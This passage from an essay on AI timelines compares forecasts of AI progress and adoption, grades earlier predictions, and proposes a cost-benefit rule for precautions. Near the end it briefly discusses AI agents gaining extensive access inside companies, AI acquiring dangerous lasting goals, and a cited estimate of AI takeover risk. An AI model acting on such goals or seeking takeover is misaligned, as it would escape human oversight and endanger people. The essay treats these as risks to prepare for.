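Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but their main claim is that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out an earlier version of this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

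Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI designed a promising drug in a week, the drug would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think people too often end the discussion there, and they want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time until an AI has certain abilities, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change course. This distinction explains some of the gap between the dates in the table. Someone could expect a TED-AI in 2028 and still expect most offices to look much the same in 2032. LEAP's panel of experts used the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies' importance to forecast AI's impact by 2040. They gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's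 and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against some dangers than others. A hospital may take five years to approve an AI that prescribes drugs, but criminals adopt new tools as soon as they work. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products, so an agent could have extensive access inside one long before the rest of the economy changes. Kapoor and colleagues themselves don't consider slow adoption a sufficient safeguard, and they call for society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, even where aligning the AI has failed.

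### How earlier forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

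Forecasters' biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

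He also underestimated progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. LEAP's experts made a similar mistake this spring. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

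Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. At 65%, an event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen in December 2027, after about 32 months.

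Todd's comparison covers few forecasts, some of them informal, and only one stretch of 18 months. The misses also aren't independent, because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and anyone who expected a return to the old rate would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together. Most of the scores come from tests with definite answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy, and Todd was among the many who correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust slow forecasts about benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to move LEAP's 2050 forecast earlier, since that forecast depends on every non-physical occupation.

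### What none of the milestones measures

Every milestone in the first table is about how well an AI performs or how much work it takes over. None requires an AI to set its own goals, or to keep a goal when its concepts change.

SAR comes closest to the first of these, because research taste includes deciding what to investigate. But a superhuman researcher could choose every experiment and still be working towards a goal the company had given it, much as the tea agent chooses its own suppliers. The closest match for changes of concept is the "Einstein Test", which Hassabis has proposed, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). An AI would pass if it were trained only on what people knew in 1911 and could derive general relativity. To do that, it would have to replace its ideas of space and time, which is an ontology shift.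 Passing would show that an AI can make such a shift, but not whether a goal it held beforehand would still mean the same thing afterwards.

The dates therefore bear on only part of Constantin's argument. Her estimate of more than ten years meant some time after 2033, and nearly all the individual forecasters in the table see a substantial chance of very capable AI before then. If SAR arrived in 2027, she would clearly have been wrong about the pace of research. The theorems connecting competence with world models would also make it hard to maintain that AI lacked a model of the field it was working in, but she could still say that it had no lasting goal of its own. LEAP's date of 2050 wouldn't prove her right either, because an AI could acquire dangerous goals long before it outperformed the best psychotherapists.

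Using these forecasts to date general agency requires a further claim about how goals develop. Soares thinks a system that can do months of research despite unforeseen obstacles already pursues goals in the relevant sense, so SAR would be a fairly good proxy for general agency. Carlsmith thinks such a system might do all that work and still be tied to its instructions. No forecaster in the table has given a separate date for when AI will have goals that outlast the task.

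### Preparing for an early date

A median is a poor guide to when preparation should start. Someone who thinks a flood will most likely come in twenty years, but that there is a one in five chance of it within three, has good reason to work on the dam now if it takes three years to build. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth its cost when

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that the danger arrives early, s is the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost. Take a precaution that would prevent a tenth of the harm. With Erdil's 20% for p, it is worth up to 2% of H. If p is 50%, nearer to Kokotajlo's view, it is worth up to 5%. The two men would disagree only about precautions whose cost falls between those figures.

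This fits what happened when they met. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that the world needs a workable plan in either case. They still disagreed about the more burdensome measures, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development. Better monitoring of agents and tighter security for the most capable models are far less burdensome than a pause, and even LEAP's experts, who put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, have reason to want them.

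The rule justifies a precaution only if someone can defend the probability of the disaster and the estimate of s rests on more than hope. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. If he is right, that would justify very costly action, but few people have assessed his estimate, and there is no record of similar events to check it against.

Preparation can also fail if it assumes too early a date. Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should SAR not arrive by the end of 2027. A government that used up its whole budget and all its political support preparing for a single year would have little left if the danger came in 2031.
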